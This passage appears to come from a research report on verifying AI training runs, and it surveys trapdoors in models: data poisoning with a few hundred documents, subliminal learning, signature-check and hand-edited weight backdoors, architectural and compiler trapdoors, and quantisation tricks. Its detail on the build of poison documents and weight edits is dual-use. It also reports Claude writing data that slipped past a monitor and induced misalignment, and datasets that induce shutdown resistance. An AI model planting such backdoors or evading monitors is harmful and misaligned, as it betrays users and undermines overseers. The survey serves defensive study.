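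Liu and Sharma prove a weaker guarantee than the table suggests. A repeat compares the sketches, the optimiser's full state and one randomly chosen weight. Suppose the sketch keeps 100 numbers per row, and a trainer changes 101 of 2 billion weights so that the sketch and the optimiser's state stay the same. The randomly chosen weight would then be an altered one in only about 1 in 20 million repeats. A change this small may not be enough for a useful trapdoor, but Liu and Sharma do not prove that it isn't.

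The method also depends on the security of the signing program, which runs on a computer the trainer controls. A trainer who extracted the program's secret could predict which steps it would repeat or sign an entirely false record. The fast version hides the secret by scrambling the program's code, and Liu and Sharma assume that nobody can forge or modify the program. They gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to produce a false record that would pass, and it failed. They do not consider this a full security audit. Their formal version replaces the assumption with a cryptographic proof that the signing program ran correctly, but the speed and memory figures are for the fast version.

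The verifier must also start with a trusted copy of the initial state, since the record does not show how the trainer chose it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that initial weights can contain a key that no efficient inspection finds. For trapdoors, it is therefore unsafe to rely on Liu and Sharma's assumption that a verifier who has the initial state file would notice any large amount of hidden information. The verifier can regenerate the initial weights from a beacon seed if the model was trained from scratch. But a fine-tuned model starts from somebody else's finished model, and an accurate record of the fine-tuning would not rule out a trapdoor that was already there.

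### Attestation by secure hardware

A security chip can also vouch for a training run. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe AICert, a prototype by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and the company Mithril Security. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component found in most servers that stores keys and signs measurements of the computer's software. The process has three stages:

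1. As the computer starts, the TPM receives hashes of the firmware, the program that loads the operating system, and important system files. Any change to these gives a different hash.
2. The system adds hashes of the training code and data, and later of the finished weights.
3. The TPM signs a certificate that links all these hashes, and a verifier compares them with the declared versions.

This approach can cover ordinary training software on graphics processors without repeating the run or producing a computationally demanding mathematical proof. But AICert worked only for fine-tuning when Aguirre and Millet described it, and nobody outside the project had audited it. It also used a virtual TPM on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so a verifier would have to trust Microsoft as well.

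Other designs train the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and signs a statement of what it ran. Su and colleagues note that AI programs in such environments can still be attacked through the processor's design or the surrounding computer.

With either design, the verifier trusts the manufacturer to have built the chip correctly and kept its signing keys secret. Anyone who obtained those keys could certify a run that never happened. A bank might reasonably accept this risk when the alternative is to trust Snoogle. Governments that want to check each other's models may find it harder to accept, because only a few companies make the necessary chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who point this out, expect it would take six to ten years to develop special verification chips and install them in data centres.

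### What a valid proof leaves open

These methods can at best certify that a computation took place as declared. If the declared data contains examples that plant a trapdoor, the trainer can process them as declared and still get a valid proof. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use their certificate to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they acknowledge that the project does not yet detect poisoned data or models. The certificate identifies the data, but someone still has to judge whether the data is safe.

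*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes existing zero-knowledge proofs as showing that the final model came step by step from the data and a random seed. Such a proof does not rule out grinding, in which a developer tries many seeds and keeps one that gives the result they want, so the verifier would still need a beacon value and a log of abandoned runs.

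Code can carry hidden information too. Liu and Sharma limit the size of the declared training program because a large one could contain a second dataset that never appears in the record. A few malicious lines would fit within any reasonable limit, so someone also has to read the code.

If the bank itself supplied the data, code and seed, a zero-knowledge proof would give it nearly everything it needs from Snoogle. If a developer instead used such a proof to keep its training data secret, the public would learn that the model came from a dataset with a particular hash, but could not search that dataset for examples that plant a trapdoor.

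## Trapdoors that enter through the training data

If the declared data teaches the model a trapdoor, every honest repeat of the training run reproduces it. Cryptographic constants largely avoid this problem because they come from short, neutral inputs. The seed for P-256, for example, is only 20 bytes long. Somebody chose the training data for the billion-weight Pythia model, and its tokens take up about 600 gigabytes at two bytes each, 30 billion times as much as the seed.

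A stranger may also plant a trapdoor in the data. If the bank gives Snoogle its own loan records, the bank knows where they came from. But developers of language models collect much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page and wait for them to copy it. An honest developer could therefore follow every rule described so far and still release a model with a trapdoor whose key belongs to someone else.

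### How much freedom the choice of data gives

Suppose a developer has collected a billion documents and drops 1,000 of them as spam. Few people would object to such a small cut, whichever documents it removed. The number of ways to choose k documents out of N is

N! / (k! · (N − k)!)

When k is much smaller than N, this gives about k · log₂(2.718 · N/k) bits of selection freedom. Choosing 1,000 documents out of a billion gives about 21,000 bits.

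| What the designer or developer chooses | Selection freedom |
|---|---|
| One of the 1,401,600 plausible curve procedures in the BADA55 experiments | 20 bits |
| One document to drop out of a billion | 30 bits |
| Ten documents to drop | 277 bits |
| 1,000 documents to drop | 21,000 bits |

Dropping a single document already gives the developer about as much freedom as the NSA could have had with the NIST curves. Dropping more documents allows more possible selections, but nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them, because the usual test is to train a model on each one. However, a developer can also calculate which examples would help plant a trapdoor.

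In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) selected training data from Tulu 2.5, a public collection of preference data. Each example contains two answers to the same request and records which one is better. The researchers scored every example by how well it agreed with an instruction describing a trait, and kept a subset that agreed well. Fine-tuning on these subsets made models flatter their users or become misaligned, meaning that they acted against their developers' intentions. The method also worked on models of a different type from the one used for scoring. Because it only selects from existing data, a developer could present it as a quality filter. However, these subsets changed the models' general behaviour and did not create a trapdoor with a key.

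A developer could give up some of this freedom by publishing the filtering code before the documents exist, for example by committing to use an independent organisation's next crawl of the web. If the crawl yields more text than the run needs, the developer could use a beacon value to select a random part of it. The developer could then no longer choose individual documents, but would still choose the filter's settings, and ten thresholds with ten reasonable settings each give 33 bits of freedom. Anyone could also still place harmful pages on the web before the crawl.

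### A few hundred poisoned documents

Data poisoning means putting harmful examples into training data. To plant a trapdoor in a language model, an attacker typically writes documents in which a trigger phrase, the key, comes just before the behaviour they want. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

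Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on 20 tokens of text per weight, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination with three random seeds.

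Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

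The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, increasing perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text (420,000 of 260 billion tokens) and 0.0035% of the standard amount of text for the smallest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The study does not cover models with more than 13 billion weights, so the number of documents needed could be different for today's largest systems.

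Making a model write gibberish is of little use to most attackers, but the researchers found a similar pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. The models mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester would be unlikely to discover it by accident.

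A public seed does not protect against this attack. The same kind of document worked with different seeds, so an attacker does not need to know the initial weights or the data order in advance.

The poisoned documents in the main experiment would be easy to recognise, because most of each one is gibberish, but they would be hard to find. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training data contains about 260 million of them. A person who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. A program that searched every document for gibberish would do much better, but it would miss poison that doesn't look like gibberish.

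### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can also change a model's behaviour without containing any example of that behaviour. Alex Cloud and co-authors discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discard every response that contains anything else.
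3. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on these lists. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal. It now names cats more often than it did before.

The same method can pass on misaligned behaviour. Anyone who read the training data would find only numbers.

Cloud and co-authors also proved a theorem that explains the effect when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher learns a trait in one small training step, which changes its weights by Δ. The student then takes one small step to match the teacher's outputs on some unrelated inputs. Write J for the matrix that describes how these outputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs have changed by about JΔ, and for a squared error the student's step is

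s = η · Jᵀ(JΔ)

where η is the step size, as before. The overlap between the two steps is

s · Δ = η · ‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. The teacher's step reduced its error on the trait, so for small steps, the student's step must also reduce that error or leave it unchanged.

For example, take a model with two weights, both starting at 0, and an unrelated output equal to 2w₁ + w₂. The teacher acquires a trait by raising w₁ to 1, which changes the unrelated output from 0 to 2. The student is trained only to match that output. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, its step is 0.1 × 2 × (2, 1) = (0.4, 0.2), so w₁ moves 40% of the way to the teacher's value. A student with different initial weights might match the same output through weight changes unrelated to the trait. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that, even with shared initial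 weights, the theorem does not guarantee that a long training run stays aligned once the teacher has moved far from the starting point.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines what happens over many training steps. It repeats an experiment by Cloud and co-authors with a small network that has ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using the ten outputs. The student started with the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on pictures of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, although its training had included no digits or labels.

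At about 78% of the steps, the student's update also slightly improved its digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that did this, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance, but the student learned to match the extra outputs just as well.

### How much depends on shared initial weights

The theorem made shared initial weights look necessary for transfer, and Cloud and co-authors had found no transfer in their tests with independently initialised models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that transfer can occur without shared initial weights, though it is usually much weaker when the student learns from lists of numbers. They used Pythia models with 160 million weights and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

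| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. In another set of experiments, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. Traits also passed between different models in these experiments, and sharing the initial weights gave no consistent advantage.

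The same researchers found that some released PolyPythia models, which were supposed to differ only in their initial weights, had not used different initialisation seeds. They had to train replacements. Nobody suggests bad intent, but the mistake shows why outsiders should check a declared seed against the actual initial weights.

Subliminal learning can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in models fine-tuned with LoRA, but it disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction given to a model before a conversation. At one setting, a student with a hidden preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 9%. Tang and colleagues got transfer in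 Pythia after adjusting all the weights, so LoRA is not always necessary. Still, an attacker who relied on number lists alone could not be sure that the trait would appear.

### Publishing the initial weights before the data

These results suggest another reason to fix the data before drawing the seed. If the initial weights are public while the dataset is still open, anyone can use them to train a teacher with a hidden trait and contribute some of its harmless-looking output to the dataset. The student will then start from exactly the same weights as the teacher, which is the situation the theorem covers. If the data is final before the seed exists, nobody can prepare such a teacher.

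This is an inference, and none of these experiments planted a keyed trapdoor in a language model in this way. Kitkana and Arora's network started from its initial weights, but it was tiny. In Pythia models, Tang and colleagues found that transfer through numbers stayed weak until late in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. With the method that uses the teacher's probabilities, transfer was close to zero for roughly the first 2,000 steps. A language model's initial weights may therefore be a poor target.

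Drawing the seed last would also give only partial protection, since some transfer occurs between models with different initial weights. It hardly helps in fine-tuning, where the starting weights are those of a finished model that is often public long before anyone assembles the fine-tuning data.

### Data that looks harmless to a reader

Developers use human readers, simple rules and other models to screen training data for dangerous content. Screening works best when the harmful part is visible in individual examples, as the gibberish was, and is much harder when ordinary-looking data has an unexpected effect.

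*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic accidentally made its model Claude Opus 4.7 less honest by training it on a dataset about business skills, and discovered this after release. Ye and colleagues built 6,575 datasets with side effects of this kind, covering eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown. When they asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 datasets, the researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

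An attacker can also practise against the screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude repeated attempts to write data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude eventually wrote data that passed and still made a small research model misaligned.

Testing a suspicious part of the data separately can also miss a trapdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. A model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for prompts with other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and 0% of the time otherwise. Longer training did not explain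 the result, because training for the same number of steps on the original 5,000 lists alone still produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model, in which training looks for the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose the number task produces a signal of strength 3 and the name Michael a signal of strength 1. Training has to find weights a and b that give the trait a value of 1 on the poisoned examples:

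3a + b = 1

The smallest solution is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The task then accounts for 0.9 of the trait and the name for only 0.1, so mentioning Michael in an unrelated question has little effect. The clean examples contain the task but neither the name nor the trait, which adds the condition 3a = 0. The only solution is now a = 0 and b = 1, so the name accounts for all of the trait.

For this to work well, the clean data has to resemble the poison, and there has to be a minimum amount of poison. With 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and was zero when all or none were. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with misaligned behaviour, although the effect was smaller. Two organisations could therefore each publish a dataset that passes a training test, even though a model trained on both acquires a trapdoor.

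### Data that earlier models wrote or filtered

Many developers now train new models partly on text from older ones. If model B wrote some of model C's training data, a checker can in principle confirm this by running B again with the same prompts and seeds. But this confirms only where the text came from, and B could have passed on a hidden trait through it. The checker therefore also needs evidence of how B was made, and of how model A was made if A wrote some of B's data. The check can't be completed if any of these models lacks public training data, which would rule out text from any of the open-weight releases in Islam and Zaman's audit.

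Testing B's behaviour is not an adequate substitute. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by fine-tuning them on invented documents. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. Tang and colleagues conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data as well as its behaviour.

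The same concern applies when an earlier model only chooses which documents to keep. Hu and colleagues' subsets of Tulu 2.5 carried a trait even though the scoring model wrote none of the text. That result comes from fine-tuning on preference data and may not extend to filtering general web text.

A developer could end the chain by using text written before language models existed and filtering it with simple published rules. Alternatively, the developer could let only models with a fully public history write or filter data. OPEN-1B, which outsiders can recompute exactly, could be the first such model, but it is much weaker than the models developers would normally choose.

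### What outsiders can do with published data

Poisoned examples must be somewhere in the dataset, which gives data poisoning a weakness that trapdoors in random weights do not share. If the developer publishes the data, many people can search it with different methods for years after the release. If a clue such as a suspicious phrase turns up later, they can search the same files again.

Using a model to search the training data would be fairly inexpensive. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, a third of what training takes. A model the size of the billion-weight Pythia could therefore process Pythia's whole training set for roughly $830. A language model in Ye and colleagues' study predicted 86% of side effects correctly, which suggests that models can catch things people miss, although a larger model would cost more to run.

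Hidden traits may also be easier to find in the data than in the finished model. Hu and colleagues looked for the instruction that best explains a given dataset. When they applied this method to number lists from teacher models with a favourite animal, 18 of the 20 instructions they recovered named the right animal. The method sometimes identified the trait even when a student trained on the same data had not acquired it, and it also worked on the subsets of Tulu 2.5. But in the number experiments, one biased teacher had written the entire dataset, and it would be harder to find a few hundred such examples among millions of ordinary ones.

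Outsiders can also train models on different parts of the data and compare them. This could expose a change in general behaviour, but to find a trapdoor they would need to know the trigger, since the models may otherwise all behave alike. Splitting the data at random could hide the problem. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly, each half contains about 125, not far above the 100 that failed to create a trapdoor in the 2025 study. Both halves might produce clean models even though the whole dataset does not. Leaving out one source at a time, such as a website or a contractor, would be more informative because an attacker's documents may well come from the same place.

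A developer can retrain a model without a suspect source even if they don't know the trigger. If all the poisoned documents came from that source, the new model won't be trained on any of them. But a new run costs about as much as the original, so a developer would want good grounds for suspicion before retraining a large model.

Developers who keep their data secret can offer a small part of these benefits. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they commit to their dataset with a structure such as a hash tree, so that they can later prove whether it contained a particular item. For example, a developer who sorts the hashes before building the tree can prove that an item is absent by revealing the two neighbouring hashes that the item's hash would fall between. If someone discovered a poisoned web page, the public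 could ask the developer to prove whether the dataset contained it. The proof would cover only an exact copy of the page, and people would first have to find the page without seeing the dataset.

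## Trapdoors in the architecture, the software and later edits to the weights

A developer can also plant a trapdoor without touching the training data or the random draws, by adding a hidden part to the network, editing the weights after training, or tampering with the software that runs the model. Verified training, meaning evidence that the released weights came from the declared run, rules out some of these trapdoors but would certify others along with the rest of the model.

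### A signature check beside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a trapdoor that works with any classifier and needs no access to its training data. It uses digital signatures, which normally prove who wrote a message. Only the holder of a secret signing key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, but anyone with the matching public verification key can check it.

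Suppose Snoogle has an honest classifier h. It treats every input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and a string of n less important bits σ. It then delivers a different classifier, h̃:

h̃(w, y, σ) = the decision that y stands for, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) in all other cases

To get a refused application approved, Snoogle sets y to "approve", signs w and y together, and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. Common signatures are several hundred bits long, so the method suits pictures or long documents better than a short loan form.

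The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, so no practical amount of testing can distinguish h̃ from h. The trapdoor is also non-replicable, unlike the ones in random initial weights. A secret password would be much weaker than a signature, because anyone who read the file could find and use it.

Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who opens the file may be able to see the signature check. They show that a network with only four layers can check certain signatures, which might make the extra part look more natural, but they don't prove that it would go unnoticed. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related trapdoor that Andis Draguns and co-authors built into transformer language models. Nobody can feasibly trigger that trapdoor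 without the key, even with all the weights, but it is not fully undetectable.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built a working version for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). The attacker hides a message and its signature in the least significant bits of certain pixels. A separate program extracts them and, if the signature is valid, replaces the classifier's top answer with another. The classifier itself stays the same, so its accuracy on ordinary pictures does not fall.

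Verified training would rule out this trapdoor if the declared architecture contained no signature check, because repeating the run would produce only h. Snoogle could disguise the check as ordinary weights in a larger network, but honest training from a public seed would not produce those weights. Snoogle would therefore have to declare the check as part of the architecture, where a reader could question why a loan classifier verifies signatures.

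### A network that further training leaves unchanged

The bank might hope to destroy a trapdoor by training the delivered model a little more. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. They convert any network into one that gives the same answers but whose weights do not move under gradient descent, the usual training method, whatever error it tries to reduce. The new network contains three copies of the original, each with an output of 0 or 1, and a final unit that takes a majority vote:

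output = 1 if v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2, and 0 otherwise

If all three copies give 1, the total is 3. Changing one weight in one copy can lower the total only to 2, which leaves the output at 1. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight alone would affect the error. Here no such change affects the error, so every training step is zero.

This result shows that further training is not guaranteed to remove trapdoors, but an attack based on it would be conspicuous. The proof requires units that output exactly 0 or 1, while most modern networks use units with graded outputs. A bank that trained the model further and found that no weight had changed would also have good reason to look for the three copies.

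A signature check can resist further training without this construction. The check's output stays negative as long as no input contains a valid signature. If a ReLU unit follows, it turns this output into zero and passes back no gradient that would change the check's weights.

### Edits to finished weights

An attacker can also change the weights directly without altering the model's structure. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), which has language models attempt such edits, assumes only that the attacker can write to the weights before distribution. The attacker could be the developer, an employee, or someone with access to the website that hosts the file.

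Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, edited image classifiers by hand. In outline, they did the following:

1. They switched off units one at a time, using about 100 pictures, to find units that the classifier hardly needed.
2. Among these, they picked the units that responded most differently to pictures with and without the trigger, and increased the weights leading into them to widen the difference.
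3. They adjusted the units' biases to keep them near zero on ordinary pictures, so that later training would barely change them.
4. They strengthened the connections from these units to the attacker's chosen category.

The trigger worked at least 96% of the time on four sets of pictures, and accuracy fell by about 3% at most. The attacker needs only a few pictures similar to the training data. Hong and colleagues don't expect any defence based on examining the weights to be complete, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt the edits. They recommend that companies training models for others attach a proof that they did the computation correctly.

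*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives a much stronger guarantee in theory. It assumes that even honest developers obfuscate their models before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. Under this assumption, and with a powerful form of obfuscation, the paper proves that a trapdoor can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

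Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and this kind of obfuscation is still impractical. If it became practical, verification would have to cover the obfuscation as well as the training. Repeating these steps in the ordinary way would reveal the original weights, which the obfuscation is meant to hide, so the developer would need a zero-knowledge proof of both steps. The public could also refuse obfuscated models.

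### Two edits designed to escape detection

In May 2026, two groups tried to extend Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantees to the kinds of image classifier people use in practice. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from an honestly trained model and edit its final layers. For each unit they choose, they replace the list of incoming weights w with

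w̃ = w + η + ξs

where s is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, ξ is a random number that sets how far the weights move along s, and η is random noise added to every entry. They also compute a faint pattern for the input picture that pushes the network's internal features along s. The edited layers amplify this push until the attacker's category wins.

The noise makes the edit hard to detect. Choudhary and colleagues compare the trapdoored model with a clean reference that has weights w + η and no secret direction. They prove that telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of detecting slightly raised variance in one hidden direction with few non-zero entries. If sparse PCA is hard, as is usually assumed, any efficient examiner's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. The proof does not establish how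 fast it shrinks, so it gives no figure for a network of a particular size.

Eggen and colleagues use a direction that the network has already learned, the one that crosses the boundary between the features of two categories, such as ships and trucks. They stretch the weights of one layer along a simplified version of this direction, then compute a pattern that pushes pictures of ships across the boundary. They conjecture, without proof, that nobody could detect the change in practice. Their argument assumes that the examiner has no clean model for comparison and cannot train one.

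The table shows some of their results. "Trigger success" is the share of altered pictures that the model puts in the attacker's category. ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer are two common types of image classifier.

| Attack and model | Pictures | Accuracy before and after the edit | Trigger success before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 86.8% → 78.3% | 1.8% → 93.5% |
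| Choudhary and colleagues, Vision Transformer | CIFAR-10 | 97.5% → 97.3% | 18.6% → 99.6% |
| Choudhary and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Traffic signs | 94.4% → 87.4% | 2.8% → 60.8% |
| Eggen and colleagues, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ship to truck | 94% → 91% | 33% → 93% |
| Eggen and colleagues, Vision Transformer | CIFAR-10, truck to car | 95% → 94% | 80% → 90% |
| Eggen and colleagues, Vision Transformer | Blood cells, basophil to eosinophil | 99% → 99% | 0% → 89% |

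Both attacks largely escaped the detection programs the researchers tried. Three such programs had an average advantage of 0.12 (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect) against Choudhary and colleagues' edit. One of the three, Neural Cleanse, missed Eggen and colleagues' edit in all 16 cases.

The results also show weaknesses in both attacks. Choudhary and colleagues' clean reference ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 86.8% on CIFAR-10, 8.5 percentage points higher than the trapdoored model. An examiner who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell the two apart without inspecting the weights. In Eggen and colleagues' truck-to-car example, the unedited model already misclassified 80% of the altered pictures, so the edit added little.

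Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce Choudhary and colleagues' clean reference model. This objection matters even more when someone can check the training. A checker who has recomputed w can detect the edit by comparing weights, without solving sparse PCA, because the noise η that hides the trapdoor from inspection makes both w + η and w + η + ξs differ from w.

Exact recomputation therefore rules out every edit in this group, including those that no efficient inspection could find. A check with a tolerance might miss a small edit. Choudhary and colleagues scale their noise to the spread of the existing weights, so it would probably be much larger than the rounding differences between honest runs. But an attacker could look for a smaller edit that stays within the tolerance.

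### Trapdoors in the architecture

Verified training does not exclude a trapdoor in the declared architecture. Every honest repeat builds the same network and gets the same trapdoor. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, demonstrated this by adding a connection from the input picture directly to a late layer of an image classifier. On the way, the connection computes

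A = avg[(e^(β·p) − δ)^α] × avg[(e^(−β·p) − δ)^α]

where p is the brightness of a pixel, from −1 for black to 1 for white, avg is the average over a small square of pixels, and α, β and δ are fixed numbers. The first factor is large if the square contains white pixels, and the second is large if it contains black ones. With β and δ equal to 1 and α equal to 10, a three-by-three chequerboard gives about 12,000, an all-white square about 2 and a mid-grey square 0. The network adds A to its normal signals, so a chequerboard in the corner of a picture overwhelms them.

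The formula contains no weights, so training cannot change it. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 80.2% of ordinary pictures but only 10.0% of pictures with the chequerboard, which is no better than chance. The researchers then discarded all the weights and retrained the network on a collection of faces. The chequerboard still reduced its accuracy to chance, while trapdoors planted through poisoned data or edited weights disappeared.

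In this version, the attacker can make the model fail but can't choose its answer, because they don't know what later layers will learn. Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain that a targeted version needs parts that treat the categories differently. They also found that the trapdoor needs a direct link from the input to a later part of the network, since earlier layers with unknown weights could otherwise scramble the trigger. Someone reading the architecture can look for that link.

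### Why people can read code but not weights

Architecture and code are suited to inspection because people write them for other people to read. A program of 500 lines of 40 characters each takes up 20 kilobytes, while a billion two-byte weights take up 2 gigabytes, 100,000 times as much. Each line of code should also have a purpose its author can explain. The bank can reject code that nobody understands, but it can't reject weights on those grounds, because nobody fully understands even an honest model's weights.

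Reviewers can still miss a trapdoor in the architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that only 37% of professional reviewers in a study by Harry Langford and co-authors noticed a malicious part inserted into a network. An attacker can make the trapdoor harder to find by splitting its trigger across several layers, so that no single part looks suspicious. Some developers also let a program search for the best architecture, and the resulting connections are hard for people to follow.

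Automatic scanners help, but their warnings need follow-up. Childress and colleagues describe a scanner called Guardian, which examined 4.47 million versions of public models and raised about 352,000 warnings of various kinds. Some concerned structures that resembled architectural trapdoors, but no public analysis has shown that anyone could trigger these structures.

A developer can make an architecture easier to check by using a standard one and explaining every departure from it. Another team could reimplement the architecture from its published description. If both versions gave identical results in a repeat of the training run, neither would be likely to contain an undeclared part. The description would have to give more than the name of a standard architecture, because Bober-Irizar and colleagues found several definitions of even well-known ones such as ResNet.

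### Compilers and Thompson's trapdoor

A compiler, which translates the code people read into instructions for a processor, can add a trapdoor even when the code and weights are clean. The ImpNet paper describes a trapdoor that a compromised compiler inserts while translating a finished model. It responds only to very specific input patterns and does not change the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Verified training does not rule it out, because the trapdoor is not in the weights.

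They trace the idea to *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden functions. When it compiled the program that checks users' passwords, it added a password of his own. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both functions to the new version. Even if someone removed every trace of the trick from the source code, the next compiler would still contain it.

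Reproducible builds are a partial defence. Developers set up their software so that the same source code and compiler always produce the same program, bit for bit. Several people then compile it on their own machines and compare the results. This exposes tampering on one machine, but not a trapdoor in a compiler that everyone uses.

Diverse double-compiling, a method that David A. Wheeler developed, addresses this problem with a second, independent compiler. To check a suspect compiler A with an independent compiler T:

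1. Compile the source code of A with T. The resulting compiler, A₁, should behave like A, although its instructions will differ because T translates in its own way.
2. Compile the source code of A again, this time with A₁, to get A₂.
3. Compare A₂ with a copy of A that A itself has compiled from the same source. If the builds are reproducible, the two should be identical.

If compiler A secretly inserts a trapdoor and compiler T does not, the comparison shows a mismatch. A match means that either A contains nothing beyond its source code or both compilers have the same trapdoor. Someone still has to read the source code, because the comparison cannot detect a trapdoor written there.

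Systems such as CertiSum, which gives identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips, allow a similar check on training. If a compiler altered the weights on one manufacturer's chips, they would no longer match the weights from the other's. To check the finished program, a bank could compile the model with two independent compilers and compare the two versions' decisions on every real application it receives. If someone used a trigger that worked in only one version, the decisions would differ.

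A model that writes training data for its successor resembles Thompson's compiler, since it can pass on a trait that nobody sees in the data. Diverse double-compiling does not work here because it relies on untampered compilers preserving the meaning of the same source code. Untampered models write different text from one another, so a mismatch between their successors would not prove tampering.

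### Behaviour that appears only after quantisation

Developers often shrink a finished model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, a step called quantisation. An attacker can exploit this by making a quantised model with a trapdoor and then looking for full-precision weights that behave normally but round to that model.

Suppose a filter blocks an input when its score is above 1, and a forbidden input's score is the sum of three weights. If each weight is 0.4, the score is 1.2 and the filter blocks the input. Rounding the weights to whole numbers turns all three into 0, so the score is 0 and the input gets through. Any weight between −0.5 and 0.5 rounds to 0, so the attacker has many ways to make the full-precision version look harmless. Testing that version would not reveal the problem in the rounded version that users run.

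Verified training removes this freedom, because the developer can no longer choose where each weight lies within its rounding interval. The rounding also needs checking. If the public accepted any file in which each weight had been rounded either up or down, the developer of a model with a billion weights would have up to a billion bits of freedom in choosing the file. The developer should therefore commit in advance to one exact rounding rule and any data it uses. Anyone with the full-precision weights can then repeat the rounding with far less computation than the training required.

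### From the first training step to the served file

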